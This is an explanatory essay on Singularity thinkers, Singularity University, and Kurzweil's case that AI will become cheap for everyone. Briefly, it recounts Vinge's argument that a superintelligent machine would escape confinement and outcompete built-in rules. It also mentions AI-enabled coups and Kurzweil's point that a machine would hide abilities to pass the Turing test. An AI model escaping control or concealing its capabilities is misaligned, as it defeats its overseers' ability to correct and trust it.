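# Technology billionaires and the Singularity as a private project

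## What the Singularity is and what it means to call it a private project

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. The word comes from mathematics, where 1/x has a singularity at zero because it is undefined there, and from physics, which uses the term for the centre of a black hole. It has been applied to human affairs since at least 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with the computer pioneer John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in history. For decades, mainly mathematicians and science-fiction writers discussed the idea, but the business press now covers it too. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) collects the views of six AI executives, researchers,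 futurists and philosophers, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

Since the late 2000s a small group of inventors, founders and investors, many of them in Silicon Valley, has promoted the Singularity, funded work towards it and built companies that might bring it about. The best known include the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the investor Peter Thiel. How much say such people have over advanced AI depends partly on money and votes, and partly on what the Singularity would be like, because the writers who developed the idea disagreed over whether anybody would be in control once the Singularity happened.

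### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil on control

I. J. Good thought people might keep control of a superhuman machine if the machine helped them to. Vernor Vinge thought they would lose control. Kurzweil thinks they will keep it, because by then the machines will be part of them.

Good was a British mathematician who had broken codes under Alan Turing during the Second World War. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This process, in which AI helps build more capable AI that then helps build the next, is now usually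 called recursive self-improvement.

Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is odd because people would rely on the machine to tell them how to control it, and Good did not work it out further. He believed that human survival depended on building the machine early, but he also allowed that the human race might become redundant. He borrowed an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world and valued the machine at a million Keyneses, though he was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative.

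He also worried that simulating every neuron in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars a neuron. He doubted that backers would provide more than about £100 million before the machine existed, but hoped that impressive work by people and computers together would attract large grants by about 1980. He estimated the machine's value and cost but did not ask who would own it.

Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, gave the event its present name. His *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Links between people and computers might grow so close that the users counted as superhuman. Biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Vinge said he would be surprised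 if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

He expected "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and he thought Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He argued that locking it up would fail because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its captors would have years, by its own clock, to find a way out. Building rules into its mind would also fail, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able than unrestricted rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals. He thought a worldwide ban would fail for the same reason, since every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and whoever gives it up leaves it to somebody else.

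The prison argument is an analogy, and nobody could test it in 1993. The argument from competition is about people and is easier to check against events. If Vinge was right, no individual founder or investor can decide whether the Singularity comes, only whether to try to get there first.

Vinge left some room for choice, writing that people start the process and can set its initial conditions. He had hoped that improving human minds, which he called intelligence amplification, would be safer than building artificial ones. But he concluded that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", because evolution has left humans with a habit of deadly competition. Vinge thus raised the fear that the Singularity might serve a few people in one of its founding texts, well before any billionaire had put money into it.

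Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defined the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He treated amplifying human intelligence as the main route to it. Machines redesign themselves ever faster, as in Good's argument, but people merge with them. In the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he described the merger as adding layers of virtual neurons in the cloud to the brain, which would increase intelligence millions-fold by 2045. According to the reconstruction of his reasoning in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he gets that date largely by extrapolating the growth of computer hardware. In a talk covered by MIT's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he described molecule-sized robots entering the brain through the capillaries and compared the result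 to having a phone in one's head. His outlook is a form of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death.

Kurzweil mostly does not see control as a problem, because he expects AI to be "an extension of ourselves" rather than a competitor, and future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological". When he quoted Good's passage about the last invention in his 2005 book, he stopped just before the condition about docility. But he printed Vinge's line about a runaway beyond control on the same page, so he was not hiding the worry. His own account is less comforting than it first seems, because he expects the non-biological part of each mind to predominate eventually. To people who decline the upgrade, he writes, the superhuman intelligences "will appear to be our devoted servants", though looking after the old species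 will take up only a trivial part of their capacity. In Vinge's similar best case, those who stayed behind might get "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". In both accounts, somebody or something else holds the control that unenhanced people appear to have.

In current debate, the milestone on the way to the Singularity is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. According to a commentary on JD Supra, Kurzweil sets a higher bar and will count a system as AGI only when it matches the best human experts in every field, which he still expects by 2029. People who disagree about when AGI will arrive may therefore be using different definitions.

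Some economists doubt the timetable. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil and compared superhuman AI to fusion power, which always seems to be twenty years away. But the shares, donations and jobs that give some people a say over AI already exist, and they would matter even if AI never produced anything Vinge would have called a Singularity.

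### Three people, three kinds of power

Good wrote his paper while working at an Oxford college and a state-funded computer laboratory, and Vinge taught at a public university. The movement that took up their ideas grew outside such institutions. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of the science writer Adam Becker's 2025 book on Silicon Valley's visions of the future, traces it through the Extropians, a circle of transhumanists who started a magazine in 1988. Its listed subjects ranged from artificial intelligence and life extension to politics, "especially libertarian". In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, whose members called for "forums where people can rationally debate what needs to be done". Most of the organizations that followed were companies and private institutions, including Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded in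 2008 with money from Google and other firms.

Kurzweil is an inventor with dozens of patents, known for early text-recognition software, electronic synthesizers and devices for blind people. He joined Google in 2012 after its co-founder Larry Page personally invited him, and his title there in 2024 was Principal Researcher and AI Visionary. His influence comes from persuading people. As far as anyone has reported, he is not a billionaire, and having a bestselling book and a job at Google does not give him a vote on what the company builds.

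Brin and Page founded Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, owns Google DeepMind, a frontier laboratory (an organisation that trains the most capable AI models of its time). Both men hold super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares and let founders control a company while owning a minority of it. At Alphabet, a Class B share has ten votes, a Class A share one and a Class C share none. According to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), Brin had 25.3% of the votes on 6 April 2026 and Page had 27.4%. That gives them a majority together, but Brin needs the support of Page or a great many other shareholders to win a vote.

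Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, and was the first outside investor in Facebook. He influences the Singularity mainly by funding start-ups, research groups and political candidates. A funder can pay an unfashionable thinker's salary for several years, which gives that thinker a chance to be heard. But a donation gives the funder no say in what the recipient later does, and people Thiel has funded can reach conclusions he dislikes.

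### What the phrase "private project" claims

Calling the Singularity a private project means claiming that a few unelected people are choosing, funding and directing a change that affects everyone. The claim may be only partly true, so it helps to ask separately who pays, who decides and who benefits.

Even within one company, different people can provide the money, make the decisions and benefit. Alphabet's money comes from its customers and investors, but its two founders can outvote all the other shareholders when they agree. The people who benefit may include users who have neither paid nor decided anything. A billionaire may stand to gain from AI without having directed it, or pay for something without getting what he wanted, so payment, control and benefit each need separate evidence.

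"Choosing" is the most contestable word in the definition. Vinge held that competition would bring about the Singularity whatever governments did, and Kurzweil presents it as the continuation of a trend older than the human species. Kurzweil compares inventing to surfing because both require catching a wave at the right moment. On this view, a founder who builds powerful AI is not responsible for its arrival.

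Becker gives a reason to doubt the picture. The trend that Kurzweil's readers know best is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Becker cites economists at Stanford and MIT who calculated in 2020 that the research effort behind it had grown eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014 just to keep the rate of doubling steady. A trend that needs ever more research continues only while somebody decides to keep funding it. That does not refute Vinge, because if a single firm stopped funding the research, another might take its place. But the funders, taken together, affect how fast the technology comes, what form it takes and on what terms other people get it. It is fair to say that they are "choosing" those things, but much less clear that they are choosing whether the technology comes at all.

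### Five levers

A person without public office can influence advanced AI in at least five ways: through ownership and votes, funding, the research agenda, political spending, and what people expect of the future.

Owning voting shares is the most direct form of power. Whoever controls a majority of a company's votes can normally elect its directors without persuading anybody else, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. This power does not extend beyond the company. Funding extends further but gives less control. It matters most when nobody else will pay, which was the difficulty Good foresaw, and less once others are providing plenty of money.

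Setting the research agenda means deciding which problems researchers work on. A chief scientist can do this without owning shares, and so can a founder who visits the laboratory and has the staff's attention. Outsiders find this influence hard to observe because companies seldom announce the projects they turn down.

Political spending is a way to influence the laws that limit everything else a company or investor may do. Donors can back candidates, fight ballot measures or pay lobbyists. Campaign-finance filings record much of the money, but they cannot show whether it changed a result, since the favoured candidate might have won anyway.

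Kurzweil has mostly used the remaining lever, shaping what people expect. Engineers choose careers and investors choose companies partly by what they think is coming, and citizens who believe an outcome is inevitable have little reason to oppose it. Becker quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who calls such ideas "guiding principles, not just amusements" for many of the most influential technologists. Lanier knows that world well, but his testimony doesn't establish how much the ideas changed what people did, since a founder who admires Kurzweil's books might have built the same company without reading them.

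### Access, control and concentration of power

Access to a technology means being able to use it, while control means being able to decide what is built, who may use it and on what terms. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a tax form has access, but control belongs to the company that trains the model, sets its price, decides which requests it will refuse and can close the user's account. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, give users part of that control because they can alter their own copies without the developer's permission. The developer still decides what to train next and whether to release it.

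Kurzweil's forecast would widen the gap between having access to superhuman intelligence and controlling it. If people come to do most of their thinking through a connection to the cloud, everybody might have access to that intelligence while the cloud's operators set the conditions under which everybody thinks.

Power is concentrated when a few people can make decisions that bind many others, who cannot effectively check them. Great wealth or influence alone does not meet this definition. Kurzweil is influential, for example, but his readers are free to ignore him. Brin and Page can jointly outvote Alphabet's other shareholders, but courts, regulators, employees, customers and rival companies may still restrain what Alphabet does, and whether they can do so effectively is a matter of evidence. The extreme case is what researchers call an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately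 seizes power by using AI to do what once needed many cooperating people. Good's condition that the machine be docile would not prevent such a coup, because a docile machine would serve whoever controlled it.

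## A school for the Singularity, backed by Google's founders

Singularity University is a for-profit company in Silicon Valley that runs short courses about fast-changing technologies. Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis founded it as a non-profit in 2008. Diamandis was a space entrepreneur who chaired the X PRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions for inventors. Until then Kurzweil had spread his predictions mainly through books and talks. The school gave him classrooms, paying students and Google's backing, so if his ideas changed what powerful people did about AI, there should be some evidence of it there.

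### The founding and the money

The founding meeting took place on 20 September 2008 in a conference room at NASA's Ames Research Center, about a mile from Google's headquarters. The writer Nicholas Carr, who had obtained a group photograph, described the day on his blog Rough Type and listed Larry Page among the speakers. The audience of a few dozen included the editor of Wired. The organisers asked everyone to keep quiet until a public announcement, and a short post by an IBM researcher who had spoken there soon disappeared from his website. Carr treated the secrecy as a joke, and it may have been normal for a product launch. Kurzweil, by then the school's chancellor, announced the school at the TED conference the following February, according to the Scientific American article *Singularity University*.

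The first press releases named Pete Worden, the director of Ames, as a founder. NASA (2009) then added a note to its own release clarifying that Worden had hosted the meeting and offered advice, but that no NASA employee had a financial interest in the school or any further part in running it. Private individuals ran the school in space that NASA leased to it in a research park.

Google was the school's first "corporate founder". The launch announcement, available as SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009), said corporate founders would play a special role in the school's "growth and direction" but did not specify the role. The physicist Richard Jones, on his blog Soft Machines, put Google's contribution at $250,000. In June 2010 Ashlee Vance of the New York Times reported that the company had given more than $250,000 and that some of its earliest employees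 had become "associate founders" by giving $100,000 each. Diamandis named twelve associate founders in HuffPost's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009). The launch announcement credited the group with time and "key relationships" as well as capital, so some members may have given little cash, and their total contribution cannot be calculated by multiplying twelve by $100,000.

Vance credited Page with helping to set up the school. The science journalist John Horgan, responding to Vance in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, wrote that both Google founders had helped, but there is less evidence for Brin's role in the founding than for Page's. The company's donation was tiny for Google and fairly modest for the school, since eighty summer students paying the full $25,000 each would have brought in $2 million.

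### Vance's article and Orlowski's lifeboat

Vance's article, *Merely Human? That's So Yesterday*, opened with Brin visiting a class through a wheeled robot that showed his face on a screen. He steered it from group to group from a computer miles away and talked about Google and other subjects. The students were taking a nine-day course that cost $15,000. A separate ten-week summer course cost $25,000 and had 80 places. Brin spent an evening with the class and lent the school some glamour, but this is weak evidence that he shared Kurzweil's forecasts.

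Vance also quoted a sceptic, the British technology journalist Andrew Orlowski, who said the Singularity was not a great vision for society of the kind that Lenin or Milton Friedman had. He called it "rich people building a lifeboat and getting off the ship". Orlowski was talking about the Singularity as a whole, and the wider argument that the rich are planning their escape needs other evidence. But his remark appeared in an article largely about the school, so it is reasonable to ask whether it applies to the school too.

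Salim Ismail, the school's executive director, replied at once. In *The New York Times explained* (2010) he accepted that the article was factually accurate, which lends some support to Vance's figures. But he objected that its narrow focus hid the school's purpose of applying accelerating technologies to global problems. A week later 80 students from 35 countries would begin the summer course. They would spend the first week with experts on home energy, clean water, food production and the reuse of consumer waste, learning what people had already tried and what had failed. Then they would study the technologies, and finally work in teams on products and services that might help. Diamandis had set the first class the goal of designing something that could benefit a billion people within a decade. Ismail called that class's four projects "a great testament to our approach" but didn't say what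 they had achieved.

Nothing in the summer course Ismail described would help a rich person get away from everybody else. But the school also sold shorter courses to executives, and at the launch Diamandis had promised them a "forward-looking radar" for how technology might transform their companies over the next five to ten years. These courses offered a commercial advantage, much like what business schools sell, rather than a means of escape or a water project. The buyers were mostly people who were already wealthy or had an employer willing to pay.

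Ismail also wrote that the technologies were probably coming "whether people like them or not", and that even someone who thought the most dramatic ones unlikely should want a place to study them, because their effects would be so large. Studying them for that reason is sensible, and people insure their houses on the same reasoning. But the belief that the technologies are coming anyway matters more for what a school teaches, because teachers who hold it have little reason to spend time on how a society might refuse, delay or redirect them.

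### What the school taught

The futurist Jamais Cascio, who took the technologies seriously, complained that the school's curriculum dwelt on the "potentially spectacular" without any grounding in how technologies and societies shape each other. He thought this left students with no good way "to filter the flashy from the transformative". They seemed to hear nothing about dead ends, bugs and failures, and Cascio argued that without those it is hard to judge whether a forecast is plausible. He wrote the comments for a Nature article about the school, and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism, published them in September 2010.

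Cascio was more critical of the sessions meant to deal with society. The economics teaching was about how to raise finance. A recent attendee had told him that the policy teaching was about the trouble that politics and regulation cause and how to avoid it. If the Singularity really is the biggest change civilisation will ever face, he wrote, a course on it ought to be more than advice for venture capitalists and "cheerleading for true believers".

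Cascio relied on what attendees had told him, and he said that many of them had been enthusiastic. Ismail had written that the curriculum spent significant time on risks. Both could be right, since a student can learn that an engineered virus is dangerous without learning how a legislature might regulate the laboratories that could make one.

Later agendas suggest that the school has accepted Cascio's point about failure, while its attention to policy varies from class to class. The sample in Singularity University's *April 2026 Cohort*, taken from an earlier class, covers a fair amount of ethics and policy for five days: a session on ethics and the future of governance, a negotiation exercise about ethics, a workshop on building inclusive automated decision-making systems, and a talk on AI policy. Judging by titles, the newer sample in the university's *The Singularity Executive Program*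 has no session devoted to regulating AI; the closest treats AI, chips and energy as contests of national power. But it does include a simulation in which a team's critical assumption turns out to be wrong, and a session that offers to cut through the hype about self-driving vehicles. Titles are weak evidence, since they reflect what the school thinks will attract applicants more than what anyone learns.

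### From summer school to executive course

By May 2014 the school had changed from a non-profit into a for-profit corporation, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Tech super PAC startups could tap billions* (2014). Singularity University describes itself as a California benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh public benefit along with shareholders' interests. Its money comes from course fees, memberships and events, and from individuals, investor groups and corporate partners. Becoming a for-profit allowed the school to have investors who own shares and profit from them, which the law does not allow with a non-profit.

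In February 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the school had lost funding from Google and cut 14 staff. The article also raised past accusations of misconduct. Rob Nail, then the chief executive, disputed much of this in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (2018). He wrote that the school itself had decided to suspend and redesign its summer course months before Google acted. By his account, Google then reduced its funding for that course but continued to support another of the school's projects, and the 14 staff had gone because they no longer had a course to run. He added that many of the accusations concerned the earlier organisation and that outside audits had found the school's employment practices compliant.

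Nail had an obvious interest in the order of events, which outsiders can't easily check. But his version and Bloomberg's agree that the summer course, which Ismail had called the heart of the school, had stopped, and that Google was no longer paying for it as before. Nail hoped Google would reconsider once the course relaunched. In November 2019, the chief executive left and the school cut staff again. Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* quoted a Bloomberg report in which a person familiar with the matter put the losses at about 60 jobs. Many of the employees heard the news while attending one of the school's summits in Athens.

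The executive course was still running in 2026, at a hotel in Mountain View, and Singularity University advertised classes of up to 120 people. It cost $15,900 for five days, or $3,180 a day, excluding travel and accommodation. Before allowing for inflation, that was more than the nine-day course in 2010, at about $1,670 a day, but less than the $12,000 the school asked for a three-day course at its launch, a price noted in KQED's *Singularities Surround Us*. One place in each class is free, according to Singularity University's *scholarship application*, with tuition and meals covered but not travel or lodging. The South African branch has moved towards longer training, and in June 2026 it relaunched its programme as a twelve-month course for business leaders, TechSmart (2026) reported.

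The school kept what companies would pay for and suspended the course that Ismail had cited in the school's defence. His defence may still have been sincere. Students who want to work on clean water rarely have $25,000, so a course for them depends on donors and is at risk when a donor such as Google cuts back.

### Any effect on who builds or governs AI?

In its early years the school made the Singularity more respectable. KQED's writer thought a Google-backed university lent "a touch of academic rigor" to an idea that had mostly been confined to science fiction. That irritated Jones, who pointed out that the school would do no research and award no degrees, and called it a vehicle for promoting an ideology. Horgan also objected to judging the idea by its backers. He wrote that he knew accomplished Catholics and Buddhists, but that their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation any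 more credible. His logic is right, but it is a less reliable guide to what people will believe, because famous names do persuade.

The school came closest to politics in May 2014, when Randi Willis, who directed its executive programmes, registered four super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates. "Let's put people in office," she told the Center for Public Integrity, adding that millionaires and billionaires came through the school and might contribute. Less than a week later, before anyone had chosen a candidate, she filed papers to close all four committees. The school called the episode an accident and said she had never had permission to create them.

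Page spoke at the school's founding meeting in 2008 and hired Kurzweil at Google four years later. The school may have drawn the two men closer, but Kurzweil was already a famous inventor and author, and Page might have hired him anyway. Thiel's foundation gave the school money, and in 2012 the school acquired the Singularity Summit, a yearly AI conference that Thiel had helped start with the Singularity Institute, a separate research group. These personal connections show that the people involved knew one another, but not that the school changed what any of them did.

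Singularity University claims more than 15,000 alumni of its executive programme. That many people would fill 125 classes at the present limit, so the figure presumably includes editions abroad or reflects a much busier schedule in the past. By the school's own count, 21% of attendees work in finance, 18% in consumer businesses and 16% in manufacturing. Technology and government account for 13% each, and most of the attendees from those two sectors may work on something far removed from advanced AI.

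One reader told Jones in 2009 that a short course can still shape a field if its graduates go on to run it. The reader cited the International Space University, on which Kurzweil and Diamandis had modelled their school, and said it had about 2,400 graduates after 21 years, many of them working for space companies and agencies. Comparable evidence for Singularity University would be a record of alumni in senior posts at frontier laboratories or the agencies that oversee them, or a decision about AI traced to the course. Nobody appears to have compiled such a record. The school instead publishes satisfaction figures. More than 92% of attendees report a positive effect on their personal or professional development, and more than 80% say they could apply what they learned at work. On the April 2026 page, more than 70% say the best part of the week was meeting the other participants.

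Those figures suggest that the school is good at building a network, and that any influence it has comes mostly through companies that use AI. A bank executive who attends may buy AI systems sooner, or buy more of them. But the companies that build those systems still decide what they can do and on what terms banks can use them.

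## Kurzweil's case that everyone will share in the technology

Kurzweil tells people who fear that the Singularity will serve only the rich that its technologies will soon cost almost nothing. He derives this prediction, and his dates for superhuman AI, from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies such as computing improve exponentially because people use each generation of tools to design the next. Since December 2012 he has made this argument as an employee of Google, which sells the technology, but he had been making it in much the same words for years before.

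### How the law works

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that evolution tends to speed up because it uses the best methods from one stage to produce the next. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, with human ingenuity in place of mutation. For example, engineers use current computers to design the next generation, and better computers let them do it sooner. As computing gets cheaper for the same performance, people also spend more on it, which speeds up improvement further.

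Kurzweil accepts that no single method improves forever. Each one follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all. But as a method nears its limit, engineers have more reason to look for a successor. By his count, computing had gone through five methods by 2001: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. The pattern rests on four changeovers, which are encouraging but do not guarantee that engineers will always find a successor.

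The mathematics is short. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W. He also assumes that people add to W at a rate proportional to V, since they do their research with the computers they have:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV

Together these give dW/dt = abW, so W and V both grow in proportion to e^(abt), which is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. He then adds N, the amount people spend on computing, which has also grown exponentially. Research now draws on all the computing in use, so dW/dt = bNV, and the growth rate becomes abN. Because N grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, which he calls double exponential growth. His printed solution contains an error. It simplifies to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly than his equations imply. But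 the curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines is a double exponential.

The roboticist Moravec (2003) worked out in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that the result depends heavily on how strongly knowledge feeds back into progress. Suppose a capability x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x^p. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is even slightly higher, x becomes infinite at a finite time, which is t = 10 when p is 1.1 and t = 1 when p is 2. If p is one half, x grows only as (1 + t/2)², which is slower than exponential.

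Kurzweil's basic model in effect sets p at 1. He calls this conservative because innovations multiply one another's effects. But the growing research effort behind Moore's law suggests that 1 may be too high, because each improvement seems harder to find than the last. The equations cannot settle the matter, so the evidence has to come from actual prices.

The growth in computing power per dollar now looks more like ordinary exponential growth than double exponential growth. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, after inflation, and that this amount doubles about every sixteen months. In 2001 he had said the doubling time was one year and falling. Doubling every year for eighteen years would have multiplied computing power per dollar by 262,144.

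Kurzweil had also stressed in 2001 that his graph curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. In a Science Friday interview about the 2024 book, he called the trend "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". He has quietly dropped the claim that the growth rate itself increases. Steady exponential growth is still remarkable, and it is enough to support his argument about prices.

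### 2029 and 2045

The 2001 essay predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain by about 2023 and of all human brains together by about 2049. Kurzweil estimated one brain at 20 million billion calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds* (Honigmann, 2024), a review of the newer book, reports that a dollar bought about 12 million calculations a second in 2005. Multiplying that by 11,200 gives about 134 trillion a second for $1,000, or about 1/150 of the forecast for one brain.

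The actual shortfall may be much smaller, because Kurzweil had assumed a simplified kind of calculation that takes at most a hundredth as much computing power as the ordinary kind. Even a 150-fold shortfall would mean a delay of less than ten years at one doubling every sixteen months. He worries little about errors in his estimate of the brain because, with exponential growth, even a huge error changes his dates only modestly.

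Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029. In a 1999 book he predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by then, meaning that people conversing with it by text could not tell it from a person. Alan Turing never specified how to run the test, and Kurzweil has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor under rules that Kurzweil considers much harder than those of other versions. He points out that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, since solving any mathematical problem instantly would give it away.

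After that he expects people to begin merging with AI in the 2030s and to reach the Singularity in 2045. He is less consistent about the size of the promised gain than about its date. In the 2024 book it is millions-fold, while *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as saying a billion-fold.

Kurzweil has not moved either date, though others now expect AGI sooner than he does. Honigmann thought that Kurzweil, once regarded as wildly over-optimistic, now looked conservative beside much of Silicon Valley. On Diamandis's podcast, Moonshots, Kurzweil noted that Elon Musk expected AGI in 2026. According to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said 2026 would bring "a lot of things that remind us of AGI" but would not convince people, which is a fair description of the year so far.

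### From luxury to almost free

Kurzweil gave his fullest answer on inequality in his 2005 book, in reply to Jaron Lanier, who found it "terrifying" that the rich might gain advantages unavailable to everyone else. The AI commentator Alan reprints the passage in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*. In it, Kurzweil says an information technology goes through four stages. At first it works badly and only an elite can afford it. Then it works a little better and is merely expensive. Later it works well and is inexpensive, and finally it works extremely well and is almost free.

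If this is right, the rich help everybody else by paying a great deal for early versions that barely work, because their money helps to pay for the good, cheap versions that follow. It would also be hard for them to keep the technology to themselves, because by the time it works well, everybody can buy it. Kurzweil thought the lag between expensive early use and cheap general use was about ten years in 2005 and would fall to five by 2015 and to two or three by 2025.

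Kurzweil's favourite example is the mobile phone. In *Will human intelligence amplication widen the divide between 'haves' and 'have nots'?* (Gonzalez and Kurzweil, 2011), a high-school student asked him whether people who could afford to upgrade themselves would leave the rest behind. He replied that information technology gets 50% cheaper at a steady rate, and that a child in Africa with a smartphone had access to more information than the US president had fifteen years before. He was still giving the same answer in 2024. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'* quotes him as saying that about three quarters of the world's people have a mobile phone and that "this issue goes away over time".

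Reaching three quarters of people is a great achievement for a device that was once a sign of wealth. But mobile phones first went on sale about forty years before Kurzweil made this claim, so the remaining quarter had already waited far longer than ten years.

Phones are also an easy case, because they handle information. In *Will Technology Help or Hinder the Gap Between the Haves and Have-Nots?*, the journalist Paul Solman (2012) was answering a viewer who had asked how a smartphone would help a disabled neighbour without health insurance. When Solman asked Kurzweil about the widening economic divide, Kurzweil raised the difficulty himself, granting that nobody can eat a phone. But he argued that housing, water, energy, clothing and medicine were also becoming information technologies. Three-dimensional printers, for instance, would make clothes at almost no cost. More than a decade later,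 people still pay for their clothes, and the viewer's neighbour would still need insurance.

Kurzweil's best example outside electronics is AIDS drugs. The first ones worked poorly and cost tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year, while by 2005 better ones cost close to $100 in poor countries, which supports his four stages. But competition from generic manufacturers did much to lower the price, so the fall depended on law and politics as well as on better technology. Kurzweil himself called it tragic that rich countries had not shared the drugs sooner, which would have saved millions of lives. Delay does more harm with drugs than with phones, because people who die waiting never benefit from the lower price.

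### What $1 million buys ten years later

Suppose the price of a given amount of computing halves every year. A capability that costs $1 million today will cost about $977 in ten years ($1 million divided by 2¹⁰). Many households and almost any small business could then afford it, but somebody who still spends $1 million will get 1,024 times as much computing.

The same holds for any two budgets. After t years, each person's capability is proportional to their budget multiplied by 2^t, so the ratio between two people's capabilities always equals the ratio between their budgets. Falling prices therefore spread old capabilities without closing the gap in relative power. At the slower rate in Kurzweil's 2024 book, the capability would cost about $5,500 after ten years and the big spender would get 181 times as much, but the gap in relative power would not change.

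Joseph Ting, who taught at a school of public health in Queensland, raised a version of this objection in an exchange of letters with Kurzweil. In *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (2014), Ting and Kurzweil agreed that phones had spread across the world. But Ting pointed out that the latest iPhone was very different from a cheap Nokia that could not reach the internet, and he expected competition and prestige to keep a similar gap between the best human enhancements and the affordable ones. VentureBeat's *Rich people will be thousands of times smarter than poor people* describes a hypothetical 2030s in which an ordinary buyer makes his brain 50 times more powerful while a plutocrat pays for 1,000 times. Both would be far better off than before, but the plutocrat would be 20 times as powerful as the ordinary buyer.

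Kurzweil can reply that relative power often doesn't matter. Someone who is ill needs a correct diagnosis, and it is no less correct because a billionaire has a thousand times as much computing power. Extra computing power may also bring diminishing returns, so that 1,024 times as much makes an answer only slightly better. Kurzweil conceded to Solman that richer people would keep buying more exclusive kinds of information, but argued that free, open-source information would let even the poorest people live very well.

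This is a good answer for health and education. It is much weaker where people compete, as in markets, lawsuits, elections or wars, because the outcome depends on who has more. Kurzweil himself relies on this kind of advantage when he predicts, in the chapter that Alan reprints, that supporters of brain enhancement will win the public argument about it because people with enhanced intelligence "will be far better debaters". If so, the first people to buy an enhancement could set the rules for everyone else while the price was still falling.

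On Kurzweil's own reasoning, the shrinking lag doesn't solve this problem, because people at the back will wait less time for each improvement but stay just as far behind. A shorter lag would narrow the gap if the rate of progress stayed at one doubling a year. Somebody ten years behind the leaders would have less than a thousandth of their capability, while somebody two or three years behind would have between an eighth and a quarter of it. But Kurzweil expects the lag to shrink because he thinks the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. If progress goes twice as fast, a delay of five years leaves somebody as far behind as a delay of ten years did before.

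### AI's users and prices in 2026

Chatbots have spread even faster than Kurzweil's account would suggest. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022 and was free from the start, so it skipped the stage at which only an elite can afford a technology. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion, about one person in seven. In October 2026 Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. Many people presumably use both, so adding the two figures would count them twice. Both figures also count a person who asks one question a week the same as a programmer who uses AI all day.

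Cheap models also follow expensive ones quickly. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026 and had released the cheaper Muse Ember by 9 November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Ember at 36 and Wonder at 44 on its index of ability, and found that Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task (*Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, November 2026). The firm scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. People with little money can now use a capable model, though one well short of the best.

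Open-weight models are stronger evidence for Kurzweil, because their users do not depend on a company's continued goodwill. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The lag depends on the task. Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026. All these lags are well below the two or three years Kurzweil predicted in 2005. If capability doubled every year, a three-month lead would make the best closed models only 19% better.

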